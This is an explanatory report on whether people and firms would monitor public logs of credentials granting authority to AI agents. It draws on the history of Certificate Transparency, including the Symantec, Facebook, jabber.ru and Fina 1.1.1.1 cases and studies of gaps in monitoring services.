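# Would people and firms monitor the authority granted to AI agents in their name?

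## Why does a log of credentials depend on someone watching it?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts for a person or firm, called its principal, by doing things such as answering mail, booking travel or ordering supplies. Banks, shops and other services that deal with the agent rely on a credential, a signed statement that others can check, to know that the principal has authorised the agent. Misissuance occurs when someone issues a credential that the principal did not authorise, whether by error, deception or malice. An agent with such a credential can spend money or open files in the principal's name without the principal's consent.

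One possible safeguard is a public log of these credentials where nobody can alter or delete an entry unnoticed. Principals could check it for credentials they never authorised. Websites already have such a system, Certificate Transparency (CT), and its history is the closest available guide to how people would treat a log for agents.

### How a website gets its certificate

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs some assurance that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank and not to an eavesdropper. The site presents a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority (CA), that the key belongs to the bank's domain name. To get one, the site's operator sends the CA a public key and proves control of the domain, typically by placing a value chosen by the CA in the domain's DNS records (the internet's address book) or in a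 file on the site. The CA then signs the certificate, and every browser that trusts the CA accepts the key. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most common type of certificate proves only that someone controls the domain, not that the domain belongs to the right organisation.

The larger weakness is that a browser will accept a certificate for any name from any CA it trusts. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, counts hundreds of root authorities, those at the top of the chain of trust, and describes each as a single point of failure. A bank therefore gains little protection from choosing its own CA carefully. If intruders take over a different CA, or if that CA's staff skip a check, the intruders can obtain a valid certificate for the bank's name. If they can also intercept traffic between the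 bank and its customers, they can pose as the bank and read or change that traffic. Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues (2017), in *Certificate Transparency with Privacy*, name the authorities DigiNotar and Comodo as the best-publicised cases and say that misissuance happens several times a year. The bank may not notice, because the rogue certificate is never sent to it.

### What Certificate Transparency adds

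CT makes the CA's use of its signing power visible without changing that power. Before issuing a certificate, the CA submits a pre-certificate, which contains all the fields of the final one, to a public log. The log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to publish the entry within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay, usually 24 hours. In most cases, the CA then embeds the SCT in the final certificate.

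The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree. Software computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each entry, hashes those fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one root hash remains. The log signs and publishes this root, which changes if anyone alters an old entry. The log can prove that it contains a certificate by supplying the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root, so that anyone can recompute the root and compare it with the published one. The number of hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a proof from a log of a billion certificates needs only about 30. A similar short proof shows that the log has only added entries between an older root and a newer one.

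Browsers give CAs a reason to take part in CT. All five browsers Treitz examined (Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave) enforce it, and the published policies require two SCTs from a small set of trusted logs for most certificates, and three for those valid for more than 180 days. The browsers check the SCT, which is a log's promise to include the certificate, but none of the five requests proof from the log that the certificate is there. This is partly for speed and partly because the request would reveal to the log which sites the user visits. Google runs that check separately, on SCTs from Chrome users who have opted in.

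Every step so far is automatic. The remaining step is monitoring, in which someone reads the log's entries and looks for certificates in a given name. Domain owners can do this themselves, as self-monitors, or use a third-party monitor, a service that scans the logs and alerts its customers to matches. The tree stores entries in order of arrival, not by name, so a monitor has to go through every entry to find all the certificates issued for one name. Hicks (2023) notes in *SoK*, a survey of log-based transparency systems, that looking up specific certificates requires a proof that grows in proportion to the log's size.

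### Log auditors and monitors

Log auditors, who are easily confused with monitors, check the log itself and not the certificates in it. They look for the two main ways a dishonest log can cheat. It can issue an SCT and then leave the certificate out, or it can show different versions of the tree to different readers. Eskandarian and colleagues write that when auditors catch a log breaking its promise, they can produce irrefutable cryptographic evidence.

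Monitors have no equivalent proof. A rogue certificate for the bank can have the same fields and the same kind of signature as a genuine one, and it can sit in a log that passes every audit. The difference is whether the bank asked for it. As Treitz puts it, the decision depends on the customer's knowledge. One organisation can do both jobs, and many monitors do check that the log is append-only as they read it, but that check doesn't show who authorised an entry.

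In a formal analysis, Treitz uses Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of protocols against an attacker who controls the network, to test whether CT always provides enough information to identify the parties responsible for a bad certificate. Without CT, they can always be identified only if there is an outside validator that every browser trusts and that is always online, which Treitz calls unrealistic. With CT, they can always be identified as long as the log is honest, and Google's checking of SCTs removes the need for even that assumption. These are real gains in trust in the log, but they don't replace the customer's knowledge of what it ordered.

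### Four conditions for detection

For a log to stop a misissued credential from doing harm, four things have to happen:

1. The credential enters the log.
2. A monitor finds it.
3. Someone recognises it as unauthorised.
4. Someone acts in time.

On the web, browsers largely take care of logging. Finding a certificate in the log depends on the monitor, and third-party monitors can return incomplete search results. Recognising an unauthorised certificate takes a person who knows what the principal has authorised, or a list that such a person keeps up to date. Someone must then get the certificate revoked and perhaps get the certificate authority (CA) penalised. Eskandarian and colleagues place the investigation and punishment of careless CAs outside the protocol.

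All four conditions must hold, so their failures compound. If each held nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones had held, all four would hold about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴), and about a third of misissued credentials would get through. Treitz cites one of CT's successes, the case against the certificate authority Symantec, in which rogue certificates turned up in the logs. CT has also failed after the logging step, as when certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the network company Cloudflare operates, sat in public logs for months before anyone raised the alarm.

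The same gap appears outside computing. Hicks reviews studies of open government and mandatory disclosure and concludes that publication creates accountability only if someone uses the information and has the means to impose a consequence. One of the studies he cites, by Ferry and Eckersley, found that accountability weakened when English local authorities had to publish datasets instead of undergoing formal audits. A log may still deter misconduct even if most people never read it, because a careless or malicious issuer cannot be sure who is looking. But Hicks accepts that transparency can work as an incentive only where the likelihood of being held to account is high, so deterrence still requires some actual monitoring.

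### An authority grant for a purchasing agent

For AI agents, the nearest counterpart to a certificate is an authority grant, a record that a named agent may do stated things for a principal, within stated limits and for a stated time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant, which delegates part of the user's authority under conditions, from an approval, which confirms one sensitive operation or widens the grant. Many agents today have nothing so explicit. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that a service often cannot tell whether a user or the user's agent placed an order.

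Suppose a joinery with eight employees lets an AI agent buy workshop supplies. The owner limits it to three suppliers, caps each order at £500 and total spending at £5,000, and sets the grant to expire after 90 days. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) list the fields that a record of such a grant would need, including the person or firm granting authority, the agent, the purpose, the permitted counterparties, the value limits, the period, and the rules for revoking authority and passing it on. They write for ChainIT, which sells identity and payment products, and they describe a design without testing it, but their list is sensible. The table compares the owner's grant with an entry that the owner never authorised.

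| Field | Grant the owner made | Entry the owner did not authorise |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The joinery | The joinery |
| Agent | The joinery's purchasing agent | The joinery's purchasing agent |
| Purpose | Workshop supplies | Workshop supplies |
| Counterparties | Three named suppliers | The same three, plus one the joinery has never used |
| Limit per order | £500 | £5,000 |
| Total limit | £5,000 | £50,000 |
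| Period | 90 days from 1 November | 90 days from 20 November |
| Passing authority to other agents | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Revocation | By the owner, at any time | By the owner, at any time |
| Issuer's signature | Valid | Valid |

The right-hand entry could come about in several ways. A thief could have the owner's password for the service that issues grants, a clerk or a piece of software at that service could have added a zero to the limits, or the owner could have clicked through a consent screen that buried the fourth supplier under a heading about routine renewal. A log auditor would find nothing wrong in any of these cases, because the log itself would be in order.

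A misissued credential is also harder to recognize than a misissued certificate. A firm with one website can ask whether it requested a certificate that week. The joinery's owner has to compare ten fields against a decision made some time ago, and perhaps check with a bookkeeper who had good reason to raise the limit. An unusually broad grant is also weak evidence of misissuance. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the principal delegates authority, since the agent may discover what it needs only as it works, so an honest principal may leave it some latitude.

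There is also less time to catch misuse. With the terms in the right-hand column, an agent could use up the grant within minutes by placing ten orders of £5,000. If a grant log were allowed 24 hours to publish an entry, as certificate logs usually are, the money could be gone before the entry appeared. The log would then help the joinery show who was at fault and prevent a repeat, but it would not prevent the first loss.

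### Logging grants or logging every action

A log could also record everything an agent does. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a similar system called PunkGo, which keeps a tamper-evident log, like CT's, of agents' actions on a computer. Such a log would help if the purchasing agent spent its £5,000 on the wrong hinges from a permitted supplier, because the grant would be valid and only a record of actions would show what happened.

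Such a record is difficult to keep because it has to hold so much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the agent's instructions, the authority it held at the time, the inputs and outputs of each tool, the chain of delegation, the outcome of each policy check, and links showing how one step led to the next. Those links take the most resources to record and search. A complete log may also contain retrieved personal data and the agent's intermediate reasoning, which would make it a prime target for thieves. Proving that the log is complete is a separate problem. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an operator who claims to log every external action needs to check the log against an independent record that every relevant action must reach, and check that record against the log.

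These costs are the main argument for logging only grants. If the joinery's agent took 40 actions a day, a full log would gain 3,600 entries over the 90 days, while a grant log would gain one, or perhaps two if the owner revoked the grant early. An owner might conceivably read two entries. The proposal is still more an idea than a worked-out scheme. Blackburn and colleagues' design comes close to it. The design keeps an append-only record of each grant, separate from the record of what the agent is, but it also preserves evidence of every transaction.

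A log of grants stays short only if the grants are broad. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and if each answer produced a log entry, the log would become as unreadable as a log of actions. Fewer and broader grants would keep it readable, but would give each agent more authority than its task requires.

A public entry like the one in the table would also compromise privacy, by showing competitors whom the joinery buys from and how much it expects to spend. Companies faced a similar problem when CT began to expose the names of their internal servers. Eskandarian and colleagues addressed it with cryptographic commitments, values that fix the content of an entry without revealing it. A log of grants could use commitments too, but a third-party monitor could then judge the terms only if the joinery shared them.

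### Logs in operation in late 2026

The Agent Name Service (ANS) keeps a public log of agent identities. Courtney and colleagues specify the service in a draft of April 2026. Each agent gets a name under a domain that its operator controls. A registration authority checks control of the domain, issues certificates for the agent and seals the registration into an append-only log, then later adds entries for renewal, expiry and revocation. GoDaddy, the domain registrar that developed ANS, says it has been in production since November 2025. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* states that an agent becomes active once its log entry exists. According to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring Verifiable Identity and Discovery* (2026), the project moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software, on 10 November 2026 with the support of eleven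 organisations.

This log records an agent's identity, not its authority. Courtney and colleagues write that the registration authority establishes only who the agent is, and that when an agent acts for a human, the human's authorization "travels separately as a delegation token". It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, a report on the launch, likewise describes ANS as covering only who the agent is. When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced its plans in June, it claimed that ANS lets others verify "what permissions [the agent] has", but the specification does not support that. For the joinery, the log would show that a certain version of the purchasing agent was registered under the firm's domain on a certain day, but nothing about the three suppliers or the £5,000.

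Other schemes leave the same gap. In April, Identity Digital (2026), a company that runs internet domains, launched DNSid, an identifier that ties each agent to a verifiable owner, so it too deals with identity. Blackburn and colleagues describe an architecture for recording authority, but not a public log already in use.

Even for identity, ANS lacks the enforcement that browsers provide for CT. Consulting the log is one of several optional checks a service can run before it deals with an agent, and It's FOSS notes that platforms have to add the check themselves. An agent can therefore operate without registering unless the services it deals with require a log entry. ANS also specifies an automated monitor that compares an agent's live DNS records and published description with the log and reports any mismatch. The monitor can detect a record that someone altered after registration, but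 it cannot determine whether the joinery's owner agreed to the registration.

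## Do domain owners watch the certificate logs?

No log of AI agents' authority has run long enough to show whether principals would read it. Certificate logs have run long enough, and domain owners' record of watching them is mixed. Google and Facebook caught unexpected certificates for their own domains within days or hours. Other owners, including Cloudflare, which runs a monitor for its customers, missed rogue certificates for months. Nobody seems to have surveyed domain owners, so any estimate of how many watch the logs has to rest on individual cases and one provider's enrolment figure.

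### Google and the Symantec certificates

On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a CA brand owned by Symantec, issued an Extended Validation (EV) pre-certificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. CAs are supposed to check an EV applicant's legal identity as well as its control of the domain. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found the entry through the CT logs. Chrome had required CAs to log EV certificates since that January, and this one appeared in logs run by Google and by DigiCert, another CA. Symantec said it came from an internal test. The certificate was valid for one day, and Google blocked its key in Chrome and saw no reason to think users had been at risk. Markham (2015) told a Mozilla mailing list in *Pre-cert misissuance* that Symantec had dismissed staff over the episode.

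All four conditions for detection held here, and the find led to the discovery of many more certificates. Symantec first disclosed that it had issued 23 test certificates in the names of five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera, without their knowledge. Google's staff then found several more questionable certificates using only the logs and "a few minutes of work", according to Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*. After a second audit, Symantec announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google demanded that Symantec explain why it had missed what outsiders could find so easily, and required it to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward.

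Monitoring worked for one owner in this case, but the case is weaker evidence about the others. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* dates the test certificates from April 2009 to September 2015, a span of more than six years. Most of the owners had little chance of seeing them, because Chrome did not require all certificates to be logged until 30 April 2018, according to text/plain's *Fight Phish with Facebook (and Certificate Transparency)* (2018). Sleevi thought that logging the ordinary certificates might have exposed the problem sooner. Some of the test certificates were for unregistered domains, which had no owner to watch the logs.

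A later batch is better evidence, because the certificates were in the logs. On 14 July 2016 Symantec misissued four certificates for example.com, a domain that belongs to ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's names. Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, reported them six months later. ICANN confirmed to him that it had not authorised them, and he told Mozilla that they were already revoked when he found them. They belonged to a larger set, which *Issue T*, Symantec's response, describes as roughly 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs, all with "test" or "example" in their details. It traces 127 of them to a single Symantec partner, CrossCert. As an outsider, Ayer could search the logs, but he still needed the owner to tell him whether anyone had asked for the certificates.

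Symantec's eventual punishment was severe. In July 2017 the Chrome team and others in the industry agreed on a plan to reduce and finally remove trust in its certificates, which Google set out in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chrome 65 stopped accepting certificates that Symantec's old system issued after 1 December 2017, and Chrome 66 stopped accepting those issued before June 2016, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, iTnews reports in *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*.

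Google owned the domain, ran some of the logs and made the browser, so it could find, recognise and block the certificate without anyone's permission. An ordinary domain owner who finds a rogue certificate has to write to the CA and wait for it to act.

### Facebook's unexpected certificates

Facebook became a self-monitor by writing software that scans all the public logs and raises an alert when any CA issues a certificate for facebook.com, fb.com or their subdomains. In early 2016 the software flagged several certificates for fb.com subdomains within an hour of their issue. Let's Encrypt, a free and automated CA, had issued them. The Hacker News (2016), drawing on an account by two Facebook engineers, reported that the company's security team traced the certificates to a hosting company that ran some of Facebook's smaller websites. Another team had allowed the host to use Let's Encrypt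 without telling the security team. Facebook finished the investigation within hours and had the certificates revoked before the host used them.

The Hacker News called the certificates fraudulent, but someone at Facebook had authorised the host to obtain them, so they were hardly misissued. The monitor had exposed a gap in Facebook's own records, which is probably the more usual kind of surprise. In *Introducing Certificate Transparency Monitoring*, the 2019 announcement of Cloudflare's alert service, Solomon observes that owners more often lose track of their certificates and panic when an unfamiliar one turns up. The third condition, recognising an entry as unauthorised, is therefore difficult even for a principal with a good monitor, because several people in a firm each know only part of what it has authorised. Facebook had a security team that could spend hours finding out, but a firm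 the size of the joinery has no such team.

Facebook's tool could not revoke certificates either. A spokesperson told The Hacker News that an owner still had to ask the CA to revoke a certificate or ask browser makers to block it. Facebook later opened the tool to the public, according to SecurityWeek, so that other owners could search for their domains and subscribe to alerts.

### The interception of jabber.ru

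Jabber.ru is the oldest Russian service using XMPP, an open protocol for instant messaging. On 16 October 2023 its administrator connected to it and saw a warning that the certificate had expired, although every certificate on the server was current. *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* (ValdikSS, 2023), an account by one of the investigators, reports that someone had set up equipment inside the networks of the two companies that hosted the servers in Germany. The equipment decrypted the users' traffic, encrypted it again and passed it on. It used genuine certificates from Let's Encrypt, which the interceptors could obtain because anyone who can intercept all the traffic to a server can also pass the certificate authority's test of who controls the domain.

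ValdikSS thinks German police probably compelled the hosting companies to do this, but nobody has confirmed it. Whoever it was could read the messages the service had stored without end-to-end encryption and send new ones from a user's account without knowing the password.

The evidence was already in the logs. When the investigators searched crt.sh, a free search engine for CT logs, they found six rogue certificates, the earliest from 18 April. They could confirm interception from 21 July, and it may have started in April. It came to light because the interceptor carelessly let the certificate for jabber.ru expire on 16 October without replacing it, though someone had obtained a new one for xmpp.ru, the service's other domain, three days earlier. The interception stopped soon after the administrators began testing the network and complaining to the hosts.

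The first condition held, but the second failed because no monitor alerted the operators to certificates in their names. ValdikSS afterwards recommended email alerts, which could have revealed the attack on the first day. Even with alerts, the rogue certificates might have been harder to recognize than they seem in hindsight. They either lacked the wildcard entry, which covers all of a domain's subdomains, or combined two domains that the operators kept on separate certificates. An administrator whose software renewed certificates automatically would have had to notice one of these differences in an alert that otherwise looked like a renewal, or notice that there were more alerts than renewals.

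Monitoring also cost money. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, published on the same day as ValdikSS's account, judged that the main alert service, Cert Spotter, was probably too expensive for many volunteer-run services, although its software was open source and an operator could run a copy. Jabber.ru was not the only service without a monitor. Snikket, which hosts XMPP servers for others, announced a day later in *On the jabber.ru MITM attack* (2023) that it would set up alerts for its own hosted domains, but it knew of no tool that suited its needs. It moved faster on a preventive measure, a DNS record that specifies which CA account may obtain certificates for a domain.

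### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare operates 1.1.1.1, a public DNS resolver, which turns domain names into network addresses. Around 60 per cent of its queries are unencrypted. For the rest, the device first checks the resolver's certificate. That certificate must contain the address 1.1.1.1 because the device has to reach the resolver before it can look up any name. An interceptor with a rogue certificate for that address could see which sites a user looked up and return false answers.

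Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve such certificates without permission between February 2024 and August 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). The certificates were conspicuous. Each was valid for a year, and they named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and listed other names such as test1.hr and ssltest5, most of which nobody had registered. Fina told iTnews that someone had entered the wrong addresses while testing certificate issuance, and that it had destroyed the private keys immediately. Cloudflare cannot verify that the keys were destroyed.

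Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within about half an hour of issuing them. The other seven remained valid for between nine days and more than three months. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used them to impersonate the resolver. An impostor could have fooled only some devices, because Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default but Chrome, Android, and Apple's and Mozilla's software did not.

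Outsiders alerted Cloudflare to the certificates. On 1 September 2025 someone posted about a possible unauthorised certificate on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two reports through its bug bounty programme on HackerOne, which invites outsiders to report security flaws. Staff misjudged both reports and did not pass them to the right people. A post to a public mailing list finally reached the team at 10:59 UTC on 3 September. Cloudflare declared an incident 69 minutes later, and within ten more minutes it had contacted Fina, Microsoft and an EU trust service provider. Microsoft was blocking the certificates by that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

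Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, had listed those three on a Mozilla mailing list and asked Fina to investigate. A Mozilla representative replied that Firefox had never trusted Fina, so Mozilla had no trust to withdraw. Other readers then looked for more of Fina's mistakes and, as with Symantec, found them easily. By the next day they had found a certificate for 2.2.2.2, which is assigned to Oracle, and several for addresses that exist only inside private networks.

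Cloudflare listed three failures in its own monitoring, besides the mishandled reports. Each of them broke one of the four conditions for detection.

| Condition | What happened with 1.1.1.1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The credential enters the log | Fina logged the certificates, though most DNS clients would have accepted them unlogged | Held, partly by luck |
| A monitor finds it | Cloudflare's monitor sent no alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses | Failed |
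| A monitor finds it | Cloudflare had not switched on alerts for all its own domains | Failed |
| Someone recognises it as unauthorised | Filtering was too weak for staff to pick out a suspicious certificate by hand, even with an alert | Would have failed at Cloudflare, but outsiders recognised it |
| Someone acts in time | Staff mishandled two bug bounty reports | About 31 hours passed between the first report and the declaration of an incident |

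Cloudflare itself called the detection "a lucky one". Most DNS clients, unlike browsers, accept certificates that haven't been logged. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* makes the same point about chat programs, and expects a more competent attacker to ask for an unlogged certificate. Fina wasn't trying to hide its certificates, so they were logged routinely. An attacker targeting DNS or chat users has good reason to keep a certificate out of the logs, and the domain owner then can't find it there, however diligently they check.

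The monitoring failures were also connected. Alerts were so noisy, because bad certificates are hard to recognise, that Cloudflare left them off for some domains. It says it handles too many names and certificates to review manually. It had the expertise, since it runs CT logs and a third-party monitor that alerts customers, and any of its engineers who read a certificate in the name of TEST D.D. would have recognised it as suspect. The joinery has no engineers, though it would have far fewer entries to check.

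### How many domains have alerts

These cases cannot show how common it is for domain owners to watch the logs, because they are public only because someone noticed something and wrote about it. Rogue certificates that nobody noticed are missing, which makes owners look more watchful than they are. Cases where an owner spotted a rogue certificate and quietly had it revoked may also be missing, which would make owners look less watchful than they are.

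Enrolment in alert services is the closest available measure of how many domain owners watch the logs. Cloudflare launched its email alerts in 2019 and charges nothing extra for them, but owners have to turn them on in their settings, according to Cloudflare's documentation. In 2026 the alerts were on for more than 650,000 customer domains, according to Yang and Nakarikanti in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*.

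That is a large number of domains, but Yang and Nakarikanti don't give the total. The alerts would cover at least half of Cloudflare's customer domains only if it had 1.3 million or fewer, which seems low for a company of its size. I wouldn't conclude more than that, since the count has other problems.

 

The figure may overstate how many owners watch the logs, because one person may own hundreds of domains and someone who turned the alerts on years ago may no longer read them. It may also miss Cloudflare customers who use Cert Spotter, Facebook's tool or their own software. It shows that watching is not limited to a few very large companies, but not what share of owners watch.

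An alert's usefulness also depends on who receives it. When the service began, Cloudflare sent alerts for free and lower-priced accounts only to the domain's account holder, while customers on business plans could name up to ten recipients. In a small firm, the account holder may be whoever set up the website, and that person may not know which certificates the firm has since ordered.

### Alert fatigue among domain owners

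People who turn on an optional security alert are presumably more careful than most, but some of them still stop reading the alerts. Attention declines when nearly every notice is routine, a problem known as alert fatigue. Solomon told customers at the launch that most certificate alerts would be for ordinary renewals, and that they could throw the email away if the details looked right. A standard Cloudflare certificate can renew up to six times a year, and each renewal sets off an alert, as do the backup certificates the company issues. An owner whose domain shares a certificate with other people's may also receive alerts that list names the owner has never held.

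Yang and Nakarikanti quote a forum post by a customer who turned the alerts off for all their sites after too many notices of normal renewals, and who wrote, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." Cloudflare's adoption figure would have included this customer's domains during the time when the alerts were still on but going unread. One forum post cannot show how many others did the same, but Cloudflare's engineers had met the same problem with the company's own domains. Yang and Nakarikanti concede that a suspicious certificate could look just like a renewal and that the important alert was easy to miss. Cloudflare now filters out the certificates it issued itself, though customers still get alerts for certificates they obtain elsewhere.

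Owners without such a filter will soon receive more alerts. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers set the rules for certificates, has voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate to 47 days by 2029. A firm with 50 certificates that renewed each once a year would receive 500 routine alerts over a decade. If it suffered one misissuance in that time, it would have to spot that alert among the 500. With 47-day certificates, it would have to renew each at least eight times a year, which would raise the number of routine alerts to at least 4,000.

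Shorter lifetimes do improve security, because a rogue certificate expires sooner. Fina's test certificates could have lasted a year if nobody had revoked them, whereas the jabber.ru interceptor needed a new certificate every three months and was caught after failing to get one. A log of authority grants would involve the same trade-off. The joinery's owner would see about four routine entries a year if the purchasing agent's grant were renewed every 90 days, but could see 365 if each grant lasted only a day to limit what a thief could do with it.

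## Do monitoring services show everything that was issued?

Even an owner who reads every alert won't see a certificate that the monitoring service overlooks. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of how often this happens. It compared five third-party monitors' search results for 6,000 websites and found that none of the five returned every relevant certificate in the logs for the names searched. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) followed six services for 52 days in early 2020 and found gaps in all of them.

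Both studies describe software as it was several years ago, and the operators have since fixed some of the faults, so the figures are a poor guide to which service to choose today. But the studies show how a monitor can fail even when the log it reads is working correctly, and this could happen just as easily with a log of AI agents' authority.

### The volume of the certificate logs

Anyone may read the logs, so an owner who distrusts the services can in principle copy and search the logs directly. Li and colleagues counted 88 public logs in October 2018, of which 50 were active and accepted certificates that ordinary browsers trust. Those 50 held 2.77 billion records averaging 5.93 kilobytes each, so a full copy would have filled about 15 terabytes. Many of the records were duplicates, because CAs submit each certificate to several logs.

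A domain owner who checked the logs directly could have skipped most of these logs, because Chrome required every certificate to appear in at least one of the nine approved logs run by Google. But from June 2018 those nine logs together gained about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day, which Li and colleagues judged to be more than an ordinary domain owner could handle.

Downloading 28 gigabytes a day takes a steady connection of less than 3 megabits per second, which many homes have, and someone running their own monitor can check the names on each record and then delete it. Keeping the software running without a break is probably harder. Sun and colleagues point out that whoever runs a monitor also has to keep its list of logs up to date and handle certificates that don't follow the standard format. Specialists have struggled with this too. Li and colleagues found that crt.sh, the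 free search engine the jabber.ru investigators later used, had left some downloaded records unprocessed for days, and in some cases for over a year.

The volume has grown since. Li, Lin and colleagues note in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (2021), the journal version of the study, that nine logs would have been enough only for Chrome. Apple accepted timestamps from any two logs on its own list, so a monitor protecting Apple's users had to follow all 42. In 2020 those logs grew by 10.8 million records, or 61 gigabytes, a day. Sun and colleagues put the total at about 15 million new records a day in 2022, up from 6 million in 2018.

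A log of authority grants could grow even faster. If 100 million agents each needed a new grant every 90 days, the log would gain about 1.1 million entries a day. If they each needed one every day, it would gain 100 million a day, nearly seven times the daily growth of the certificate logs in 2022. The joinery's owner would almost certainly pay someone else to find one entry among so many.

### Searches for 6,000 websites

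The five services in the first study were crt.sh, Censys (a commercial search engine for internet data), SSLMate (the company behind Cert Spotter), and search tools run by Google and Facebook. Each handled searches differently; some included a domain's subdomains automatically, while others needed a separate search. Li and colleagues worked out each service's rules by trial and error and adjusted their searches so that all five should have returned the same certificates. They then removed expired certificates and counted each pre-certificate and its final certificate as one.

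The researchers also needed something to compare the results with, but nobody has a full list of the certificates issued for other people's domains. If such lists existed, there would be little need for CT. They therefore pooled everything the five services returned for a site and treated the pool as the set of known certificates. On 27 October 2018 they searched for the 1,000 most popular sites. Of these, 18 had no valid certificates in the logs, and the other 982 had 382,051 between them. On 6 January 2019 they searched for 5,000 less popular sites, 1,000 from each of five bands of popularity. The table gives the results for the most popular sites and for the least popular band, where 772 of the 1,000 sites had certificates.

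| Service | Known certificates missing, top 1,000 sites | Sites with incomplete results (of 982) | Known certificates missing, sites ranked 500,001 to 1,000,000 | Sites with incomplete results (of 772) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 120 | 0.2% | 7 |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 104 | 0.8% | 11 |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 289 | 6.0% | 160 |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 164 | 0.9% | 15 |
| Google | 52.3% | 546 | 6.7% | 73 |

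A few very large domains account for much of the high percentage of certificates missing for the top sites. SSLMate missed nearly half of the certificates, but its results were incomplete for only about one site in six. It refused searches for four domains, including amazonaws.com, because their subdomains belong to other companies' customers, whose names a search would expose. Amazonaws.com had 43,306 certificates, which could explain about a quarter of SSLMate's shortfall. Across all 6,000 sites, most incomplete results lacked ten certificates or fewer, according to the journal version by Li and colleagues.

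A firm like the joinery would have fared much better. Sites in the least popular band had about eight certificates each, and each of the five services returned more than 90% of them. Censys and crt.sh returned more than 99%. This is consistent with the 90% chance assumed earlier for each of the four conditions for detection.

Those rates describe ordinary certificates, but an attacker can choose what kind of certificate to request. Sun and colleagues warn that someone who knew of a fault in a monitor could craft a certificate to exploit it. The monitor could be far more likely to miss that certificate than an average one, however small the site.

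The true gaps may also be larger than the table suggests, because a certificate that all five services missed would not be in the pool. Li and colleagues tested this by adding services to the pool one at a time. Together, crt.sh and SSLMate had 334,605 certificates for the top sites. Adding Censys brought the total to 373,634, Google to 376,308 and Facebook to 382,051. Since the fifth service still added more than 5,000, a sixth would probably have found more.

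A smaller experiment avoided the problem because the researchers obtained 102 certificates from Let's Encrypt for domains they owned, so they knew exactly what each service should return. Four of the services returned every certificate within eight hours of its entry in the logs, but Facebook's tool was still missing 21 about four weeks after the first were issued. With only 102 certificates, all from one CA, the experiment provides little evidence about unusual certificates, but it confirms that a monitor can miss ordinary ones.

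Browsers would have accepted nearly all the certificates the services missed. In the journal version, Li and colleagues counted 314,344 certificates missing from at least one service's results, and all but seven came from CAs that the major browsers or operating systems trusted. The services were no better at finding Extended Validation certificates than ordinary ones.

### Why the services missed certificates

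The journal version by Li and colleagues found 96.6 per cent of the missing certificates in ten logs, all of which SSLMate, Censys and crt.sh read. The services must therefore have lost most of the certificates somewhere between downloading the logs and displaying the results. None of the services appeared to read all 50 logs, though Li and colleagues couldn't be certain because Google and Facebook didn't publish their lists. But SSLMate read more logs than Censys or crt.sh and missed more certificates.

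The researchers could study the services only from outside, so their explanations are incomplete, but they identified several causes:

- crt.sh had fallen behind in processing what it downloaded. In August 2018, when its backlog was larger, its results were incomplete for 500 of the top 1,000 sites, compared with 104 in October.
- Google's tool often failed to return a certificate if the logs held only its pre-certificate. These cases made up 76.9 per cent of what it missed for the top sites.
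- Censys was missing certificates from a few particular days in October 2017. It told the researchers that problems during a data migration in mid-2018 might be to blame. It was restoring the records, but some were still missing in January 2019.
- Some services limited how many results a search could return, though this affected very few domains.

The services' replies also varied. Censys investigated and gave an explanation. SSLMate and crt.sh said they would look into the matter, but the researchers heard nothing further. Facebook gave no meaningful reply, although its tool was returning all 102 test certificates after May 2019. Google didn't respond before the first paper went to press, but later told the researchers that a bug it fixed in July 2019 had caused about 86 per cent of its missing certificates. A separate error in reading some domain names accounted for another 10 per cent.

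Google's fix is encouraging, but the case also shows that a large fault can last a long time. Google had invited site owners to use its website to look up all of a domain's certificates and check that none had been issued incorrectly. For the top 1,000 sites, the website was returning fewer than half of the certificates, and site owners had no way of telling because an incomplete list looks just like a complete one.

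### Six services over 52 days

A single search can't show whether a missing certificate will appear later or never. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated their searches every day from 25 January to 16 March 2020. They tested the same five services and a sixth, run by the CA Entrust, on 3,996 domains with 964,050 certificates in total.

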